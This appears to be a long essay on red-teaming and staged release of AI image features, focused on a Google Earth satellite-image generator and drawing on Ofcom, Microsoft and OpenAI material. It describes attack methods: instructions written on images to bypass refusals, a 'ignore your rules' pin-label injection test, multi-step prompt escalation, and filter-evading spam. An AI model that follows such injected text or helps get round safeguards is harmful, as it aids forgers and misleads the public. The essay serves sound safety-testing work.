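Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found that three-quarters tested only text and few tested more than the system's capabilities. That count is now old, but a later survey of more than 200 safety evaluations also found that most focused on the model and left out its setting (cited in Wang, Knight and colleagues, *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, 2025).

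Weidinger and colleagues give the model's developer the main responsibility for capability tests and consider the maker of the application best placed to study its effects on users. Google was both, which should have made it easy for the two teams to share results but may also have led each to assume that the other had done the work.

Google gives similar advice to outside developers. Its *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* tells them to test a product's intended and unusual uses, vary the topics and global contexts, and use the results in launch decisions. In its toolkit for responsible AI, Google adds that test prompts must cover every content policy for each use of the product. Following that advice for Google Earth would have meant testing the misinformation rule on edited satellite views.

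### How Microsoft's red team works

Microsoft's red team has put much of this into practice. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations since 2021. They recommend starting with possible real-world harms and working backwards to how an adversary might cause them. To find those harms, they ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A mistake or an attack matters far more in a product that summarises patients' records than in one that helps a novelist, even though both might use the same language model.

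They also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, especially when they target parts of a product that the model's testers ignored. In one operation, a model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text. But it often complied when the red team wrote the same instructions on a picture, which a test limited to typed prompts would have missed.

"Create image" also took an image of the current map view as input. Google said the feature used only overhead imagery, so a user's own pins and labels should not have reached the model. A product tester could have checked this in a few minutes by naming a pin "ignore your rules" and pressing the button.

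McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car together with the road layout, speed limits and weather, whereas most safety work on advanced AI looks at the model apart from any particular use. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which deals with groups of AI agents, argues that a team can reuse a test procedure in a new deployment but has to run it again there instead of relying on earlier results, and again after any change to the model, prompt or rules.

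### Turning five questions into tests

A launch team can put this advice to work by answering five questions in order and designing a test from each answer.

Testing starts with what people trust the service for. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend that, before building anything, a team should agree on what the product must never do. People trust Google Earth to show what a place looks like and, through its dated archive, when the place changed, so it must never supply a false view that passes for a genuine one. To test this, the team mixes generated views with real ones and asks people who use the service to verify information to tell them apart. For a news app, the team would test whether readers mistake a generated picture for the outlet's own reporting.

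Next the team asks who would gain from abusing that trust. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends basing profiles of attackers on real intelligence. Some already existed for satellite pictures. NPR describes fake images of a damaged American base in Bahrain that circulated in Iranian media early in the war with Iran. Someone had apparently made them with Google Earth imagery and Google's AI. Real satellite pictures later showed different damage to the base. Other possible attackers are a campaigner who wants to show a migrant caravan at the border, a trader who would profit if people believed an oil terminal was on fire, and a resident fighting a planning application.

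Each tester then plays one of these people, with that person's goal and resources. Wang and colleagues suggest asking how many attackers there are, what they can afford and how often they can try. The tester playing the prankster gets a couple of free pictures a day, while the one playing the state propagandist gets a paid account, a week to work and software for cropping out the visible mark.

The third question is what the feature adds to the tools attackers already have. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that the feature was "just streamlining the process", and he expected more fakes as a result. A team can measure the difference by giving two groups of testers the same task. One group uses the new button, while the other takes a screenshot of the map and edits it with an ordinary image generator. Saving three minutes will hardly matter to a government, but it may matter to someone who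 would otherwise not have bothered. Without this comparison, the people deciding whether to launch have only opinions about how much risk the feature adds.

Then the team lists every way a picture can leave the product. In Google Earth these included screenshots, copies saved by the browser and photographs of the screen. Testers try each one and check what remains of the provenance marks. If the product lets users share projects, they should also open a saved project from a second account. A fake attached to the right spot on the map, inside Google Earth's own window, might look more official than the same picture on X.

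Last, the team asks who could be hurt. They might include people who live near the supposed disaster, emergency crews who respond to it, and victims of real attacks whose evidence others dismiss as fake. The answer determines which places and languages to test. People in Washington could quickly disprove a fake flood at the Capitol, but one in a remote district of Bangladesh might take much longer to disprove. A team that tests only famous landmarks will test the fakes that are easiest to expose.

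### Ofcom's stages and costs

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, is more specific about staff and time than most writing on the subject. Ofcom prepared the paper by interviewing experts, talking to companies and taking part in exercises.

Ofcom divides an exercise into four stages. First, a company assembles the team, defines the harm and writes scenarios, including the kinds of people the testers will imitate. The team then runs the prompts. Next, it calculates the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce the harm. Finally, the company acts on the results, for instance by adding filters or retraining the model.

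To estimate the cost, Ofcom imagined a social media service, popular with children, that wants to add a chatbot able to produce text and images. The service tests whether the chatbot will produce content that encourages eating disorders. Its team has an AI specialist, a specialist in that harm and ten technologists. They write prompts by hand, use a language model to expand them to 10,000, and sort most of the chatbot's output with automatic classifiers.

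| Phase | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the exercise | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

If the phases follow one another and everyone in a phase works at the same time, the exercise takes 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks. That fits what Ofcom heard about Google's AI red team, which typically spends one and a half to three months on an exercise. The estimate leaves out the cost of computing, which Ofcom expects to be minor for most services, and of fixing whatever the team finds.

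Companies are most likely to neglect the last stage. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip it because they are eager to launch. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask whether red-teaming as a whole might be "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. A product test can fail in this way as easily as a model test. Ofcom's safeguards against this are to set the threshold for an unsafe result in advance, reserve time for repairs, and keep open the option of cancelling the release or limiting it to a few trusted users. It gives the example of OpenAI, which restricted its voice-copying tool, Voice Engine, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

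### A test plan for an image tool on a satellite map

A company that wants to add a tool like "create image" to a satellite map could start by testing six kinds of event: an explosion that leaves a crater, a large fire, a flood, a military build-up, a crowd of refugees, and a new building that would be alarming in the wrong place, such as a nuclear plant. It would try each in five kinds of place: a hospital in a war zone, an oil terminal, a government building, a border crossing, and an ordinary residential street.

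The team words each request in two ways. One is blunt ("add a bomb crater next to this building"), and the other gives an innocent reason ("show this site after an explosion, for a rescue exercise"). Native speakers write both in English, Arabic and Bengali. Six events, five places, two wordings and three languages make 180 prompts. Image generators give different results each time they run the same prompt, so the team runs each one five times, for 900 attempts.

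Some combinations will be silly, but a complete grid makes the results easier to interpret. Each language accounts for 300 attempts and each event for 150. If the tool refuses most of the English requests and few of the Bengali ones, the filter probably depends on English words. If it treats the hospital and the residential street exactly alike, the safety stack is probably not using the location, which is the most useful information a map provides. Ofcom warns that red-team results are hard to compare because every exercise is different. Running the same grid on the next version partly solves that problem.

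If the tool lets a request through one time in five, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will refuse all five attempts and look safe. In a test for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times, but doing the same here would take 9,000 attempts. Testers could use fewer attempts by repeating only the most dangerous of the requests that the tool refused all five times, since a request that succeeded even once has already revealed the problem.

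For every attempt, the team records the following:

| What the team records | How it finds out |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool refused, and which layer stopped it | Logs from the prompt filter, the input check, the model and the output check |
| Whether the picture shows what the tester asked for | A tester compares it with the request, since some models quietly draw something milder |
| Whether a lay viewer believes it | Members of the public see it on a phone for a few seconds, with a short caption |
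| Whether an investigator believes it | A specialist examines it for ten minutes with the usual tools |
| Whether the marks survive | A tester takes a screenshot, crops it, sends it through a messaging app and checks for the visible and invisible marks |

The two tests of realism measure different dangers. A picture that fools the public but not an investigator can still do harm in the hours before a correction spreads. If it also fools the investigator, it threatens the service, because people can no longer rely on the map to show that the picture is fake. The analyst at the Federation of American Scientists who put a fake missile silo beside a real one was running a small version of this second test.

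Lay viewers need to see real pictures mixed in with the fakes. If the tool produced all 900 pictures and the team added 900 real ones, having five people judge each picture would take 9,000 judgements. Ninety volunteers could make 100 each in just over half an hour, at 20 seconds a picture. But people who know they are in a test look harder than people scrolling through the news, so asking them directly whether a picture is real would understate the danger. It is better to ask what happened in the picture and note who raises a doubt. Afterwards, the team must tell the volunteers which events were invented.

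Investigators are scarcer, so they might see only the most convincing picture from each prompt. If two investigators each spend ten minutes on every picture, 180 pictures take 60 hours of work. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that reviewers often reach saturation after about 20 hours, so the team would need at least three investigators to share the work.

The grid leaves out multi-step requests, but users of "create image" could refine a picture step by step. Wang and colleagues argue that testers of chatbots should prioritize such multi-step attacks over single requests. The team could add 30 sequences, one for each pairing of event and place, that begin with something innocent. For example, a tester might ask for a construction site, then broken walls, then smoke.

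The test also needs legitimate requests, because without them a tool that refuses everything would look safest. Google suggested some in its instructions, including a park with a playground on an empty lot and a street with more trees and bicycle lanes. The team should add harder ones, such as a flooded neighbourhood for a council's planning meeting. Running sixty legitimate requests five times each would give a rough estimate of how often the tool wrongly refuses.

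### Who should do the testing

Automatic graders can handle part of this plan. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, well enough, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity. Judging whether a crater looks right for a particular weapon also takes specialised knowledge.

Investigators should be among the first people a map company asks, because they know how others have faked satellite pictures and which details give a fake away. Emergency services can judge how they would respond to a picture. A fire chief who saw a convincing image of a burning chemical plant might send crews before anyone had verified it, and the team needs to know that before it decides how serious the failure is.

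People who know the local language and politics will think of requests that staff at headquarters would miss. When the safety company ActiveFence tested language models in seven languages, native speakers wrote or translated the prompts. Ofcom reports that their prompts for Bengali hate speech used the phrases of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists hostile to Hindus. A tester translating from English would be unlikely to produce those phrases. In testing a map, local experts would know which picture of a ruined temple, mosque or bridge could start a riot.

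Language may matter less than this suggests. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a small model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well, although its safety training had been in English. However, they did not test less widely used languages, and a filter that correctly processes a request in Bengali can still fail to account for the significance of the building it mentions. They recommend redefining harms for each political and cultural setting.

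Testers without AI expertise are also useful. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, hired outside hackers through the company HackerOne and paid them for each weakness they found in its image and chatbot features. Snap began with about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images. Ofcom's paper quotes a member of Snap's safety team who was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters with creativity and persistence.

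Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor prefer outside testers is that a company has an incentive not to look for misuse it can't prevent. It benefits from finding faults it can fix, but if its testers find one it can't, it must either drop the product or knowingly release something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that outsiders can have agendas too. A consultant who hopes for another contract may not be much more independent than an employee. A company can reduce this problem by setting the fee in advance and letting the testers publish their findings after launch.

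When testers are brought in matters as much as who they are. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) criticises public testing events for inviting people only to evaluate systems companies have already built. Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming at the outset by asking whether the product needs AI at all. For Google Earth, this could have meant an hour's conversation with a few investigators about a sketch of the button. Van Ess told NPR that the trouble was a fake "made inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true", an objection he could have raised without seeing any generated pictures.

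### Cost, secrecy and distress

Product teams reasonably object that testing the whole feature in every product takes too much work. If a company puts one image model into 30 products and spends 143 person-days testing each, the total is 4,290 person-days, or nearly 20 years of one person's work. The company may replace the model before the teams finish. Testing the model once takes far less work, and the results apply at least partly to all 30 products.

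But the 30 products don't all need the same amount of testing. Ofcom advises companies to match the effort to the risk, and expects an exercise to cost less when a team repeats it. A birthday-card maker might need an afternoon of testing, while a map, search engine or news app needs the full plan. At two minutes an attempt, one person working by hand could finish all 900 attempts in the basic grid in only 30 hours. Most of the remaining cost is for human judgements, and a team could begin with a sample. A small company may still struggle to pay for investigators and translators in several countries, in which case it should probably launch in fewer.

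Secrecy is harder to deal with because companies dislike showing unreleased products to outsiders, and the outsiders a map company needs most include journalists, whose job is to publish what they learn. Some would refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement, and others might sign one and then be unable to warn the public if the company ignored them.

Companies do give outsiders access before release when they consider the risk serious enough. OpenAI gave about 50 outside experts access to its language model GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and according to Ofcom each spent 10 to 40 hours testing it over six months. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of testers and their level of access as decisions to make for each exercise, so a company doesn't have to show every tester everything. It can ask investigators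 in general terms how they would abuse a tool that edits satellite views, without naming the product or the launch date. It can also have employees use the tool and show outsiders only the resulting pictures. Any confidentiality agreement with testers should expire at launch.

The team should also keep its test pictures on a closed system and print a large label across every copy that leaves it, because a folder of 900 convincing fake attacks and disasters would be dangerous if it leaked.

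Testing can also harm the testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers on red teams need access to mental health support and ways to step back from the work. On Snap's project, the platform blurred explicit pictures until a tester chose to reveal them. Anthropic set up online spaces where its testers could talk to each other about the work and other things.

It is easy to underestimate how much satellite views can distress testers, because they contain less gore than most material that content moderators see. The local experts the plan depends on may know the hospital in the picture, or have relatives on a street that the tool has shown under water. A company that asks someone from Gaza to judge whether a bombed hospital looks realistic should explain exactly what the pictures show before that person agrees, and let them skip any place they choose.

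## Releasing in stages and learning from use

A feature's users will think of abuses that its test plan doesn't cover. Many product teams therefore put more trust in staged release, which lets them watch the first few users and fix problems before anyone else gets access.

OpenAI has long argued that companies learn about misuse by releasing their systems. It makes the claim most strongly in its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI argues that release shows it how people misuse its systems, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case at Stanford University the year before. In the transcript, STVP's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he approves of red teaming and external audits but expects more capable models to need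 an "even tighter feedback loop" on how people use them.

### What users taught OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's best evidence comes from GPT-3, a language model that it opened to outside developers in June 2020. Its staff had prepared mainly for dangers that research had led them to expect, such as misleading political content. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how OpenAI stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model, often for purposes that had barely featured in the original risk assessments. Some were writing spam for dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies.

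OpenAI had also capped the length of the text its model could produce, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried longer texts with a few customers, it saw that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and it came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. More red teaming might not have corrected the focus on long articles, because the testers would probably have shared it.

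OpenAI gives no figures for each kind of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how far off its forecasts were. But the company had been studying the misuse of AI since 2018, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the surprise.

Google made the same argument after a much more public failure. In May 2024 it gave all American users of its search engine AI Overviews, AI-written answers that appear with the search results. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of bad advice, such as using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the episode, Google said it had tested the feature extensively, using red teams, samples of typical searches and a share of live search traffic. But it wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

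Google's tests could have missed the error in its AI Overview about how many rocks to eat because the question would not have turned up in a sample of typical searches. According to Google, practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss the subject seriously. The AI Overview linked to one that appeared to, a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Google then made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts.

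This is weaker evidence about misuse than about errors. Google noticed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce bad answers, but the people typing them mostly wanted to make the feature look bad, and the answers were wrong even though no one meant to deceive.

The episode is also an awkward example for supporters of staged release, because AI Overviews had already been through a trial. Google had introduced the feature a year earlier as an experiment called the Search Generative Experience (9to5Google, 2024). Either the experiment didn't reveal these failures or Google didn't fix them. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* then reported that the feature would reach hundreds of millions of people within a week. Releasing it to a few million people first would probably have been enough to find the glue answer.

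### Two early staged releases

The best-known early example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use it for malicious purposes, so the company released four versions, from smallest to largest, between February and November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits before each larger version. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) warned that malicious use of the third version, or a finding by one of the company's research partners, might affect the release of the fourth.

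One of those partners, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The second version scored 6.07 out of 10, the third 6.72 and the fourth 6.91. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small increase between the third and fourth versions made the company more inclined to release the fourth. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

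People still disagree about whether the caution was necessary. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had worked on the release and objected. He replied that OpenAI released the model gradually, "with lessons shared at each step", as its later philosophy recommends (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The lack of visible misuse can't resolve the disagreement, because it could mean either that the model was harmless or that the delay helped.

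DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, is a closer precedent for "create image". OpenAI first gave it to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist, and in July it started inviting a million more. More than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day by the end of September, when OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) announced that anyone could sign up.

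The first group had made about 3 million images by mid-May. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those as violations and closed the accounts responsible. That is at most about 1.5 confirmed violations per 10,000 downloaded or shared images. OpenAI used what it learned to improve its text filters and its system for detecting violations.

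### The parts of a staged release

A company can use a waitlist to control how fast the number of users grows, and vet applicants to control who gets access. It can also limit a feature to countries where it has staff who know the language and politics. Rate limits cap how much each person can make. DALL·E's first paying users, for example, got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). A cap like this hinders spammers, who need many images, but it may not stop someone faking an air strike, who may need only one good picture.

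A company can also hold back the riskiest functions. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in 2025, it restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people and of any video, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. A map company could similarly hold back a feature for sensitive places. Google could have opened "create image" for Tokyo and Mountain View, which it used in its own examples, and kept it closed for Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. That would have prevented some of the most alarming demonstrations, though not the one showing a collapsed Eiffel Tower. The company would have to keep updating the list of restricted places, because a war or an earthquake can make an ordinary town sensitive overnight.

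While the group of testers is small, staff can look at everything it makes. If 200 testers each make ten pictures a day for two weeks, they produce 28,000 pictures. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each will need about 78 hours, which is a week's work for two people. After a wide launch, the company has to rely on classifiers to pick out suspicious requests, and staff see only a sample. So the early stages are the only time when a company can check every picture for misuse that its classifiers don't recognise.

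Classifiers that monitor for misuse can miss a lot. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write a different advertising message for each website it targeted. The spam went unnoticed for four months, and OpenAI closed the account only after the security company SentinelOne reported it. A release therefore also needs a reporting channel that people who don't use the product can find, and someone on duty to read the reports.

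Teams also have to decide when to widen access. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI said it hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained "confidence in our safety system". Nobody outside the company could check that condition, and competition can easily make a team feel confident too soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* noted that Midjourney had opened its image generator to the public in July and Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August, shortly before OpenAI dropped its waitlist. OpenAI credited better filters, and both the filters and the competition may have contributed. A team can partly protect itself from this pressure by writing the condition down before the trial begins. For example, it might require that every abuse found at one stage has a fix that has passed a retest before the next stage opens.

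Finally, the company needs a switch that turns the feature off without taking down the rest of the product. Staff should test the switch before launch and agree who can use it at the weekend.

### How companies release image features now

Companies now seldom make people wait for access to a new image model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2. Google put Nano Banana 2 into more than half a dozen products when it launched the model in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 with speed, image quality improvements* (2026). These products included tools for film-making and advertising. Google added the model to Google Earth in July.

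OpenAI now does much of its learning between versions. It built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on those for Images 2.0, and says it adds new ones for risks that emerge as the models improve. This is iterative deployment, which means releasing one version after another and using each to improve the next. Unlike staged release, it doesn't require limiting any version to a small group. Nolan noticed that OpenAI left the term "staged deployment" out of its 2025 statement, although the company did say there that it might release future models only to trusted users.

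Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases versions often and changes little each time. Putting a slightly better image model in the same chatbot is a small change, but "Create image" was a larger one. Although the model had been public for five months, Google was giving it to a new audience and using it on top of pictures that people use as evidence.

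The release of Sora 2 shows that companies can still start with a small group of users, but that doing so may achieve little. OpenAI gave the Sora app, which it has since closed, to its own staff for a week and then to people with invitations. Yet BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* reported that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, while it was available only in the United States and Canada. Large numbers of its clips also appeared on other social networks, so the invitations limited who could make the videos but not who saw them.

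### Meta's Instagram feature

Three weeks before the Google Earth launch, Meta had withdrawn an image feature of its own. On 7 July 2026 it released Muse Image, an image generator inside its chatbot, Meta AI. Users could type any adult's public Instagram account name to put that person in a generated picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that this function was on by default. Account holders who objected had to find the setting and opt out, and Meta did not notify people when someone made a picture of them.

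Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Meta replied that it had built in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, who runs the lab that made the model, told Axios that Meta was "being thoughtful" about what to do next.

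Meta removed the function on Friday afternoon, just over three days after launch. In an update to its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over how their public content was used. It conceded that the feature had "missed the mark." The rest of Muse Image stayed online.

Meta had limited the launch to some countries, but that restricted only who could use the tool. Someone in a country without Muse Image could still have a public Instagram account, and nothing in Meta's announcement suggests that those accounts were excluded. Google put no country limit on "create image". Meta let people opt out, though inconveniently, while Google offered no opt-out to people living in places that its users could depict being bombed.

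The companies also explained the two withdrawals differently. Meta said the feature itself was a mistake and ended it. Google said it withdrew its feature because of pictures that seemed to break its rules, and it promised better guardrails.

Meta hardly needed a public release to learn what people would object to. Its staff knew before 7 July that the function was on by default and that nobody would be notified. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), an article from the law firm CMS, observes that the technology wasn't especially new and that the objections were mostly about the use of people's public posts. Meta would probably have heard the same complaint if it had asked the actors' union before release.

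### Who pays for the lessons

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". Chaudhry's further claim that no other industry would be allowed to do this goes too far, since drug companies also test on people before they know all the risks. But people in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and an ethics committee has normally approved the trial. The Instagram users in Meta's pictures had not agreed to take part in a test, and neither would a family in Gaza whose local hospital appeared in a fake.

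OpenAI responds that gradual release helps the public too, because people learn what the technology can do while it is still fairly weak. The Google Earth episode offers some support for this. Van Ess's post reached millions of people, and some of them will now be slower to believe satellite pictures, possibly including real ones.

Switching a feature off doesn't remove the pictures people have already made with it. Meta had advertised that users could "download and share anywhere" the pictures they made with Muse Image. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, notes that people who opted out could not remove existing images of themselves. Rolling a feature back can also make a fake harder to investigate. During the AI Overviews affair, people circulated faked screenshots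 of dangerous answers about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and Google advised anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. Once Google had removed "create image", nobody could rerun a suspicious request to check whether the tool would produce the same scene.

A company can reduce this problem by keeping a copy of everything its testers make. OpenAI had internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, according to its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). A map company with 28,000 trial pictures could easily let fact-checkers search them all. The search would find only copies of pictures from the trial, but those are the ones the company is responsible for.

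Another weakness of small trials is that the people in them behave too well. OpenAI chose DALL·E 2's first users because it trusted them, asked them not to share realistic faces, and closed the accounts of those who broke the rules. A low violation rate in that group is weak evidence of how the public would behave. A small group is also unlikely to run into a rare failure. Worse, a serious adversary who gets into a trial has good reason to behave. A forger who finds a way around the filter while the company is checking every picture does better to save it for the full launch, because using it during the trial would only get it fixed.

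Supporters of staged release can reply that the company could choose a better group of early users. It could ask investigators like van Ess to misuse the feature deliberately, and admit other users from the waitlist without instructions to see what unusual requests they make. This is a good answer, though the investigators' part is red teaming. It still wouldn't catch a forger who waits for the full release, so monitoring has to continue at full strength after the last stage opens.

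### Does a fast rollback count as success?

Google's defenders could say that the Google Earth episode shows the approach working. Google removed the feature the day after users found the problem, and no picture from it seems to have fooled the public before then. Months of private testing for the wrong dangers might have taught Google less. Treating every withdrawal as a disgrace could also lead companies to defend bad features for longer. Meta and Google deserve some credit for withdrawing their features within days.

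However, such a quick discovery counts against the launch, because a private trial with 20 researchers would very likely have found the problem too. Releasing a feature to millions of people makes most sense as a way to find failures that appear only at that scale, such as the one on the question about rocks. If anyone can find a failure on the first day, the company skipped a smaller stage or ignored its results.

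A quick rollback also shows only that a company responds to misuse it can see. Van Ess and the newsrooms announced their fakes, whereas AkiraBot's operators kept quiet and continued for four months. Commenting on AI Overviews, Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* predicted that Google would slow down or reverse course only when it benefited from doing so. That may be too cynical, but embarrassment clearly helped in both July cases, and a faked warehouse in a local planning dispute would not embarrass company executives.

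The off switch therefore worked in both cases, but the release plan failed. A small trial would have spared Google most of the trouble if the company had invited the right people and been willing to act on unwelcome feedback. Some of those people would have said that no filter could fix the feature, because they objected to having any image generator inside Google Earth.

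## Whether image generators belong in services people use to check facts

That objection is about which service the generator is part of. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, compared the feature to Oxford University Press adding a generator of made-up words to its online dictionary. The made-up words might all be harmless, but readers would have less reason to look anything up there.

Van Ess made the same case about maps in CTV News' *Google launches new satellite image AI tool, alarming researchers*. He complained that Google had spent 20 years building the reference the world checks against and then added "a button that makes things up". He argued that a forgery made there doesn't have to look convincing on its own, because "it inherits the credibility of the map it was born on".

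Ross Burley, head of the Centre for Information Resilience, a London group that investigates disinformation, told AFP that trust in satellite imagery "could be irrevocably damaged overnight". GeoConfirmed suspected that the tool's only practical use was making and spreading disinformation. The Map Room's *Geospatial Trust Is Hard to Win and Terrifyingly Easy to Lose* (2026) quotes Ed Parsons, a former Google employee, who warned that "nothing on the screen can be trusted" if anything on it can be AI-generated.

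The Federation of American Scientists worried more that people would doubt real pictures. Suppose overwhelming evidence shows that an army bombed a school. The army's government could generate a competing image that shows the school still standing or suspicious tunnels underneath it. It could also simply call the genuine picture a fake. Van Ess wrote, in a note that Hong quotes, that an official who wants to do this doesn't need to use the tool and only "needs everyone to know the tool exists".

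The critics claim that people will believe fake pictures because they trust the map, and also that people will reject real ones because they have stopped trusting it. Both can happen, since many people believe pictures that suit them and dismiss those that don't. But publicity about the feature should make people more suspicious of fakes and make real pictures easier to deny, so anyone testing the critics' case has to measure the two effects separately.

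### How Bellingcat checked Russia's MH17 images

The MH17 investigation shows what investigators trust when they use Google Earth. Russia's defence ministry released six satellite photographs on 21 July 2014, four days after the airliner was shot down. Bellingcat (2015) examined three of them, which the ministry said showed a Ukrainian military base north of Donetsk on 14 and 17 July. The ministry meant these images to suggest that a Ukrainian Buk anti-aircraft missile launcher had been active around the time of the crash.

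The investigators compared Google Earth images of the same base from several dates in 2014. *Russia's Defense Ministry Doctored MH17 Satellite Images* (Bodner, 2015) describes one clue, a pool of fluid that grew over time. Its size in the ministry's photographs best matched Google's images from June. Crop patterns in another photograph suggested it was taken about a month before the date the ministry had given. Bellingcat then obtained a commercial satellite image of the base from 17 July and found multiple differences from the Russian picture of that date.

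Bellingcat also used error level analysis, which looks for uneven compression in an image file, and reported signs of digital editing. Some image forensics specialists consider this technique unreliable, but the dating doesn't depend on it.

Bellingcat's *How to Find Historical Imagery of Russia's Faked Satellite Photos* (2015) explained how anyone could repeat the main check without relying on Bellingcat's screenshots. Readers could install Google Earth Pro, enter a pair of coordinates, switch on historical imagery and move a slider through the dates.

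"Create image" would not have changed the result of this check. The generated pictures never appeared in the main map, as Google said in its defence, so on 31 July the slider still showed the same base with the same pool of fluid. Google had not mixed generated scenes into its archive; if it had, Parsons's warning would be right.

However, most people never move the slider. Deepfake Watch points out that investigators often finish a case by publishing a Google Earth screenshot beside the picture they are checking, and that these screenshots appear in news reports, human rights reports and court submissions. A court can ask an expert to repeat the check, but someone reading the news on a phone will probably just look at the screenshot. If the feature damaged trust, it more likely damaged trust in these screenshots than in the archive.

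The Federation of American Scientists also fears that governments will press mapping companies to disguise missile silos with realistic fake scenery. Companies already hide some sites, usually with obvious blurring. In 2018 the Federation reported that Yandex, a Russian company, had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. Undetectable changes to the archive would be far worse for investigators than anything "create image" did, but governments could request them whether or not the public had access to an image generator.

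### What the feature added to existing tools

Google's defenders can reply that forgers could already take a screenshot of Google Earth, paste it into an image generator and ask for a bomb crater. On this view, the feature should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how to assess marginal risk for AI models that anyone can download. Assessors first establish how much of a threat exists without the new technology and how well existing defences work, then how much the technology adds to the threat.

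For a map, this means comparing how many fakes succeed with the button and without it, rather than counting all the fakes made with it. Suppose 1,000 people a month each fake a satellite picture with existing tools, and 2 per cent of the pictures, or 20, fool a large audience. Google then adds its button. Of the 1,000 forgers, 600 switch to it and succeed as often as before, producing 12 successful fakes. Another 2,000 people who would not otherwise have faked a picture also try it, and 1 per cent of them succeed, producing 20 more. The button now produces 32 successful fakes a month but has added only 20, because the other 12 would have happened anyway.

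The numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends mostly on how many people would take up forgery because of the button. That depends on how much easier or more rewarding the button makes it.

| | Screenshot and a separate image generator | "Create image" |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes | About a minute or less |
| Skill | Capturing the view, uploading it and typing a request | Typing a request |
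| Realism | Real terrain, with quality depending on the generator | Real terrain, edited by Nano Banana 2 |
| Credibility | Depends on who posts the picture and what the caption says | The same, plus the chance to show it inside Google Earth's window |

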